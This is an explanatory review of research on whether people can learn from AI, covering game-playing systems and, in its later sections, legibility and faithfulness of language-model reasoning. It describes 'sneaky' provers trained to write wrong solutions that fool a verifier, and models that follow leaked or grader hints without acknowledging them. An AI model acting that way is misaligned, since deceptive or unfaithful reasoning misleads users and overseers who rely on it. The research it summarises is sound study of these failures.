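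In both games, players given the algorithm's tip finished the final round significantly faster than every other group. (The paper's text gives their average in the normal game as 22.5 steps rather than 22.99.) The average gains were modest, closing about a fifth of the gap between players without a tip and perfect play. In the disrupted game, 19 percent of players with the algorithm's tip achieved a perfect score by finishing in the minimum 34 steps, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group. The difference was much smaller in the normal game, where 35 percent of players with the algorithm's tip achieved a perfect score, compared with 24 to 29 percent in the other groups.

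"Server should cook twice" is good advice even though the server is the slowest cook, because cooking all four burgers would occupy the sous-chef for 32 steps, before any chopping or plating. Earlier players had realized that the server should help, but the tip they chose did not go far enough. The baseline tip was correct, since the sous-chef does plate twice in perfect play, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. This was probably because it drew their attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time.

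Many players initially ignored the algorithm's tip. One wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive", but tried it after running into trouble. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. More players followed the tip from earlier players, but those given no tip acted the same way about as often, so that tip mostly described what people would have done anyway.

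Bastani and colleagues also found that players went beyond the literal tip. Those told that the server should cook twice became more likely to have the sous-chef plate twice. They also became more likely to have the server chop only once, which is part of perfect play but was not a tip in any group. The researchers' interpretation is that players combined the tip with their own experience. But some of the change may follow directly from the tip, since a server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time to chop. The tip stayed on the screen in every round, so the experiment did not measure how well players performed without it.

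### Turning planning strategies into instructions

Falk Lieder's research group has used reinforcement learning to discover good planning strategies that account for the time and effort people spend gathering information. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), the group turned these strategies into flowcharts. The flowcharts improved decisions but were tedious to use, because people had to think of a possible next step and then check whether the chart allowed it.

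Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, asked 42 people to follow the same strategy, presented either as a flowchart or as written instructions for what to do next. With the written instructions, 85.2 percent of people's clicks agreed with the strategy and each trial took 21 seconds, compared with 68.8 percent and 32 seconds with the flowchart. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand, then built an algorithm to generate similar ones by filling in templates with words for the particular task.

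A second experiment tested the generated instructions on two more realistic problems, with 55 people who received them and 54 who did not. In one task, participants chose the cheapest of three mortgages but could look at only three of the nine interest rates. The instructions were to start with the long-term rates, which applied for 25 years. People with the instructions chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for those without. In the other task, participants planned a road trip, and the instructions were to check the most distant hotels first because prices varied most there. People with the instructions scored an average of 276 points, compared with 237 for those without.

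People were free to ignore the advice, but it stayed on the screen throughout. Becker and colleagues say that their experiments cannot distinguish people who understood the strategy from people who just followed the advice. They contrast these aids with tutors the group had built earlier, which gave feedback on each planning step and made people wait after poor choices. People trained by these tutors planned better in a different environment, which is much closer to evidence of learning.

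### What made a rule learnable

The successful rules were short, but some short rules failed. "Sous-chef should plate twice" failed even though it is no harder to understand than "Server should cook twice", which succeeded. A useful rule also had to change a decision that mattered and that people would otherwise have got wrong. The best rules replaced difficult planning with something easy to check or do, such as counting pairs or looking at the most distant hotels first.

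People did much to make the rules usable. The researchers supplied the idea of a pair, and Becker and colleagues chose the wording of their instructions after testing several versions. Bastani and colleagues simplified their algorithm's output into instructions about one worker and one task because players in pilots couldn't apply combinations of tips. As with ALLURE, the programs found good rules within a vocabulary that people had chosen.

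One sound example from a small game is enough to show that a correct explanation can make learners worse. Small games are much weaker evidence for a general limit on how complex a rule can be. The Island Game sessions lasted about an hour, and someone with a week to practice might well master a seven-clause rule. Deciding what to teach is also unusually easy when a game's best strategy is known. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategies for some difficult problems may be too complex for any verbal description to approximate well.

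## Can experts learn from a machine that plays better than they do?

The beginners in the earlier experiments needed short rules in familiar words. A chess grandmaster already knows the vocabulary of the game and can often work out the purpose of a sequence of moves without an explanation. But grandmasters have less left to learn, and there may be no words for what remains.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, new ideas from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched inside the program for ideas that people did not seem to have, then taught those ideas through examples alone.

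### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers wanted a way to find the idea behind such a plan without naming it first.

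AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows many possible lines of play and settles on one. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers searched two of these layers for concepts, one of which has 16,384 activations.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in this space of activations. In practice, that means a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it considered and rejected, and solved this problem:

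minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* ≤ *T*.

*z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* moves of the rejected line, and *T* for the length of the lines. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. Setting every weight to zero would meet the condition as written, so a working version also has to require some minimum difference between the scores. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

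Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (5, 2, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they describe a possible concept that uses only the first activation. A single comparison leaves many other concepts possible, so the researchers narrowed them down by adding more rejected lines, which branched off from the chosen line at different points.

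They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. If an idea separates these versions, the program learned it late in training, so it is less likely to be basic.

### Two filters

Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas, or applied to only one position. The researchers first checked whether they could teach each concept to a weaker "student" network, an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. They trained the student on other positions that showed the concept, then measured whether it agreed more often on the test positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20 percent requirement, so it is unclear how many concepts failed because a student could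 not learn them.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They then tried to rebuild each concept from AlphaZero directions and, separately, from the same number of human directions. A concept passed only if the AlphaZero directions gave the closer match at every number of directions tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

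A concept is "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. Some player may still have known the idea already. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that strong chess networks represent the game differently from humans. In a different network that plays at grandmaster level, they could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. But an unfamiliar representation may contain nothing a person could use, so AlphaZero's concepts still needed to be tested with people.

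### The grandmasters' results

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each stage usually had four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters never saw a name or description of a concept. The researchers count 36 to 48 puzzles per person, which apparently includes the initial puzzles twice.

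*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure in more detail. The grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for the first stage, one for studying AlphaZero's lines and two for the final stage. The researchers marked an answer wrong if the player chose the right move for the wrong reason. This rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it also makes the scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

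| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gave only percentages, with the fourth grandmaster's final score at 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives the score as 7 of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, although the new counts imply 9.

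One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for a particular concept, but two of the four new ones. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking a black pawn to attack it from h6, and then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the protection around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade of 9 points for 6. Here the trade leaves White ahead because the pawn is on h6, and White would be losing otherwise.

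In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that the link between the puzzles is not obvious. If the grandmaster learned a general method, nobody has written it down in a form that another player could use.

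After studying, the grandmasters solved more puzzles than before on eight of the 13 concepts, the same number on three, and fewer on two.

### Did they learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this standard error is inconsistent with their other figures. A total gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, of which eight went up, three stayed level and two went down, has a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. In the best case, the *p*-value would be about 0.02. A sign test, which counts only the eight rises and two falls, gives about 0.11. The results suggest improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error.

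The study also had no control group. The final puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles between stages at random and each person had only a few. An hour with AlphaZero's lines may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, a possibility the journal version discusses. Schut and colleagues think players of this standard are less susceptible to this effect because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but these players also knew by the final stage that the natural move was often wrong.

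The experiments with networks give another reason to take this possibility seriously. These did have a control, a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than the control, even when tested on random positions. The selected positions were evidently good training material in general, and the same could be true for people. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have checked this by also testing each of them on new puzzles from a colleague's set. Equal improvement on both sets would have pointed to a general effect.

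The test counted a grandmaster's move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but a position can have several good moves, and a player who found a different, nearly equal one would have scored zero. The test therefore measured whether the grandmasters' choices became more like AlphaZero's, which is not quite the same as whether they played better.

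The grandmasters also had to work out the reasons for themselves. The researchers showed them only lines of play, to avoid the errors that a generated explanation might introduce. World champions may learn a good deal from moves alone, but *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players cannot follow. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now justify their moves in English, which might speed up human learning. It is not obvious that such explanations would help, so the grandmaster experiment is worth repeating with explanations for half of the concepts.

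The journal version is more cautious than the earlier one. It includes the raw counts, discusses priming, and describes the results as only a "proof of concept". Schut and colleagues also call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in a separate abstract on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the individual answers are private.

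### Professional Go after AlphaGo

There is much more data on Go, but no experiment of this kind. In March 2016, AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. Superhuman programs became publicly available the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

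They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have played. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 49 percent, the professional's move scores 97. Unlike the scoring of the grandmasters' puzzles, this measure gives nearly full credit for a move that is nearly as good as the program's.

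Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known games earlier. Shin and colleagues identified each game's "novel move", the first to produce a sequence that nobody in their database had played before, and compared its quality with that of other moves. The table shows their estimates relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

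| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 percentage points |
| Novel | −0.61 percentage points | +0.50 percentage points |

Before AI, playing a novel move usually weakened a player's position. Afterwards it did almost no harm, though novel moves were still slightly worse than ordinary ones on average. By this definition each game has only one novel move, so the extra improvement in novel moves, spread over 60 moves, adds less than 0.01 points to the average. If novelty caused much of the overall gain, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps by making players more willing to question traditional moves throughout the game. Shin and colleagues leave that causal link for future research.

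### Seeing the analysis

A before-and-after comparison cannot show by itself that the programs caused the improvement. Two other studies of Go, summarized in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), strengthen the case. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that move quality was fairly stable until a free, open-source program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

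The other study used a natural experiment. Go players with access to the new program improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. Military service might also leave less time for Go, so access to the program may not have been the only difference between the groups. The comparison still addresses the possibility that something else improved everyone's play in 2017.

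Professionals could replay AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol from March 2016, but the improvement that Choi and colleagues measured began only when players had a program they could run themselves. This timing suggests that people needed more than examples of superhuman play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly concludes that observing an AI's actions may not help much, but observing its "reasoning processes" does seem to improve decisions.

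For a Go program, that reasoning consists of candidate moves, estimated chances of winning and likely continuations, with no principles stated in words. The new programs also let players ask about their own mistakes and try out alternatives as often as they liked. Any of these features could have produced the benefit, and the historical data cannot separate their effects. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction to their method, so that a grandmaster could play a rejected move and see how AlphaZero would reply.

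### Principles or memorized moves?

Professionals could have improved by memorizing what the programs played, and some copying is likely. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that how often human moves match those of a superhuman program has risen steeply since 2017, and raises the possibility that players copy AI solutions and pass them on.

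Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain the whole improvement:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after the arrival of superhuman AI.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, but quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
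- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred moves, where a memorized sequence would no longer apply. Those replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself to the pre-2016 records, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that players were reciting whole games. They are less effective at ruling out memorization on a smaller scale, because Go players learn local patterns, such as standard corner exchanges, and can use them when the overall position is new. Someone might also memorize a program's second-ranked move, or a different program's top-ranked move, which the analysis would count as a departure from the optimal move.

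The later-game results are the best evidence that players learned something more flexible, because the players had to decide which patterns suited an unfamiliar position. They may have gained a better sense of when to use a known pattern, which is something between a memorized move and a principle they could state. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give professionals positions that share a principle but no local pattern with the ones they had studied. It would also help to ask for reasons as well as moves, as Schut and colleagues did.

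Players have had more time to learn from Go programs since Shin and colleagues' data ended. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) covers 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024 and describes the programs as ubiquitous in serious study. Few serious players now learn without them, so it is harder to find a comparison group.

### Why elite chess players did not make the same jump

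In chess, Bilalić and colleagues found no comparable improvement among the best players. They analyzed over 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. The top players had improved gradually since the mid-1990s, as chess programs grew stronger, and the juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The top players showed no visible benefit from the neural-network programs that arrived in the late 2010s. Their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly in part because games were faster and tournaments moved online during the pandemic.

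Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said in 2019 that it had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages, and went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020. The measured quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career, but below its peak in the early 2010s. A player can adopt a program's style without making more accurate moves, so grandmasters' enthusiasm for AlphaZero's ideas is weak evidence that those ideas improved their play.

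One likely reason for the difference between the games is that chess players could already practice with superhuman programs by the mid-2000s. The new technology raised the best chess programs' ratings by fewer than 30 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The best Go program before AlphaGo was rated about 2,000, far below the top human's nearly 4,000, and later programs passed 5,000. Within a couple of years, Go professionals went from having no useful machine opponent to having one they could not beat.

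Earlier chess history fits this explanation. Bilalić and colleagues cite work by Gaessler and Piezunka on the 1980s, when West German players had regular access to chess computers and Soviet players did not. The West Germans improved more, and the computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines.

The studies also measured different parts of the game. Shin and colleagues included the opening and stopped at move 60, because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated early in a Go game. Bilalić and colleagues discarded the first ten moves of each chess game, since elite players know them by heart. A grandmaster who learned a better opening from a neural-network program would therefore score higher only if the later moves were also more accurate.

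## How can language models be trained to write steps that people can check?

AlphaZero and KataGo can show people good moves but cannot explain them in words. Language models write out their reasoning, but training them to solve problems better can also make that reasoning harder to read.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that it rewards models largely for getting the final answer right. A grader checks the final answer, and if it is right, training makes everything the model wrote more likely, including any invalid steps. Steps that a reader needs can disappear if the model can reach the answer without them, and digressions that help the model, such as solving the problem a second way, can multiply.

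For *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

The researchers then gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would have scored only about 50 percent. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people took longer on the highly trained model's solutions than on less optimized ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance declined most on problems the model could not reliably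 solve, where a check is most useful.

### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who could not solve the problem alone but might be able to follow a good explanation.

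The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. Without soundness, the prover could succeed by learning whatever style the verifier tends to accept.

The researchers used about 100,000 machine-generated problems as well as an existing set, and gave half to each model so that the two never trained on the same problem. Each round went as follows:

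1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to give the right ones higher scores. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. The prover practices two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
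3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. They then restart both models from their original states and begin another round.

A wrong solution that fooled the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next. The process ends when the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution and *A* the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Let *c* be 1 if the solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let *r* be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The prover's reward is

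*c* × *r* × (*V* − *A*) if *V* is greater than *A*, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a batch contains four solutions with an average score of 1.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, wrong | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is penalized more for writing solution C, which is right, than for writing B, which is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues put convincing the verifier ahead of correctness because training went better that way. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the two roles settled into different styles, and they suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward they chose, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round,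 but hardly at all in the last.

In theory, the ideal game reaches a stable outcome exactly when solutions are complete and the verifier is sound. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, which a real neural network cannot do, so the researchers had to test how well the method worked in practice.

### What the game achieved

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. One of its early attempts, at a problem about lemonade sales, avoided the arithmetic and discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". OpenAI gives a better example, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the third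 round is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained to attack them generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could anticipate the verifier's mistakes.

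The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The original model had been trained on human-written mathematics, and by the end the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as that model's, but not easier.

Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. But most adults could have solved the problems themselves with a little more time. The method also needs known answers during training, and the researchers tried it on only one kind of problem. User studies have since tested more directly whether written steps help people catch an AI's errors.

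*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that researchers have mainly used such games to train models. It describes one exception, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer it gives a user. People have to write that verifier by hand, but it checks each individual answer, which training alone cannot do.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model that OpenAI had trained only for correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in OpenAI's experiment at about 60 percent with the game and 80 percent without it. OpenAI reported that the game kept half of the improvement from ordinary training, which implies that the model solved about 40 percent of problems before either kind of training.

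Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because the prover's reasoning had to both find the answer and explain it. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. This would also avoid pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they feared might encourage the model to hide its intentions.

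Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. Next, they trained a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions, again through a game against a verifier. In one role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In the other, it was given the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

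| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. Kim and Lee call this "faithfulness", but it means only that the final answers match, so the translator could replace every step of the solver's reasoning and still count as faithful.

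The table also does not show whether the translations are easier to check. Accuracy was bound to hold up once the translator had learned to copy the answer. Kim and Lee observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them with people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not work through the problem before writing its solution. A fairer comparison would let the prover do so.

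The solver's wrong answers, about 43 percent of the total, raise another problem. A good translation of a wrong solution should make the error easy to find, but the reward encourages this only weakly. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses more reward the further its score rises above the batch average, but a below-average score brings a flat penalty of −2, which is always worse in the batches of four that Kim and Lee used. The translator therefore gets the most reward for a wrong solution when the verifier scores its version slightly above average. A clean write-up could then hide an error that was visible in the solver's messy original. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the related point that exposition can be too smooth.

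More recent models show signs of a similar tension, with exceptions. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, gave a much weaker model the first part of each, and tested whether it could finish the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was close to third in accuracy, ranked first.

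Shorter reasoning was not reliably more helpful either. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens (word fragments), but ranked only seventh for helpfulness. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. The ranking might be quite different with human readers, who, unlike a small model, would tire of reading thousands of repetitive tokens.

### When the stated reasons leave something out

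The game trains for legibility but doesn't ensure faithfulness, because the verifier judges only whether the written argument seems right and never sees what produced the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something that should influence a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39 percent.

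In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

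| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged influential hints 69.7 percent of the time, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful.

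These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. We can safely conclude that reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the answer, but we can't give a single figure for how often.

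*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may add a subtle bias that builds up, mostly unmentioned, as the model reasons, so there may be no single step where a reader could expect to find it. The reader then lacks a reason that helped determine the answer, even though the omission is not necessarily an attempt to deceive.

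### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

An explanation may leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. If *a* is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *b* is the accuracy with it, their measure is

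(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent produces 9 of the 30 possible percentage points of improvement, or 30 percent.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Explanations provided between 11 and 37 percent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

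However, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

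*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations on people as well as AI judges. People saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations made both groups more accurate. For the AI judges, explanations the model wrote after answering helped about as much as its chain of thought, with average gains of 31.5 and 30.2 percentage points respectively for a weaker judge, and 15.6 and 14.9 for a stronger one. Reasoning written before an answer is therefore not necessarily a better guide to a model's behavior than an explanation written afterwards.

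### When faithfulness matters

Suppose a model sees the answer 45 in a leaked answer key and then writes a solution to the problem about Shawna's father. It never mentions the key, but the steps are valid, so a student can still learn the method from them. If the key had listed 75, any complete solution reaching that answer would contain a mistake that a careful reader could find.

But the valid solution could mislead someone deciding whether to use the model for next week's problems. It suggests that the model can do this kind of mathematics, though the model may not have a leaked key next week. A faithful account would have shown them that this success was weak evidence of its ability.

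Faithfulness also matters when the steps do not prove the answer, as with the lending system and the applicant's postcode. A doctor could confirm every medical reason a model gives for a diagnosis and still not know that the patient's age was the deciding factor.

### What current products show

Most users of the leading commercial models cannot read the models' full reasoning. The developers' documentation describes what reasoning programmers can obtain when they build products on these models, and those products cannot display more than that.

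Anthropic's *Thinking* states that Claude's raw chain of thought is never returned. Programmers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models show nothing by default. Anthropic says that summarizing prevents misuse, and some of its models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking. The Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries.

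OpenAI's documentation says the company also withholds the raw reasoning of its current models, including GPT-6.2, and provides a summary only on request. It also limits how programmers can reuse the encrypted reasoning, partly to guard against distillation, which means training another model on the first one's output. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models likewise provide only summaries, although customers pay for all the reasoning the models generate.

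Open-weight models are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services running its open-weight models can return the full reasoning, which OpenAI does not offer for the models it hosts.

A typical user therefore reads the explanation in the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The final answer resembles Kim and Lee's translation, since the model writes it for the reader after working on the problem. It may be much clearer than the raw reasoning, but it can also leave more out. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the open-weight models mentioned influential hints in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

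Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but ordinary editing could explain much of it, since final answers normally leave out most of the work behind them. Either way, someone trying to judge the model is missing the same information. Summaries might restore some of that information or remove more of it, and outsiders cannot tell which without the original reasoning.

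## Do written steps help people catch an AI's mistakes?

If a language model's answer is wrong, a written explanation might help readers notice, because they can find the bad calculation or false statement in it. The explanation might also make the wrong answer more convincing, since fluent reasons can reassure a reader who never checks them.

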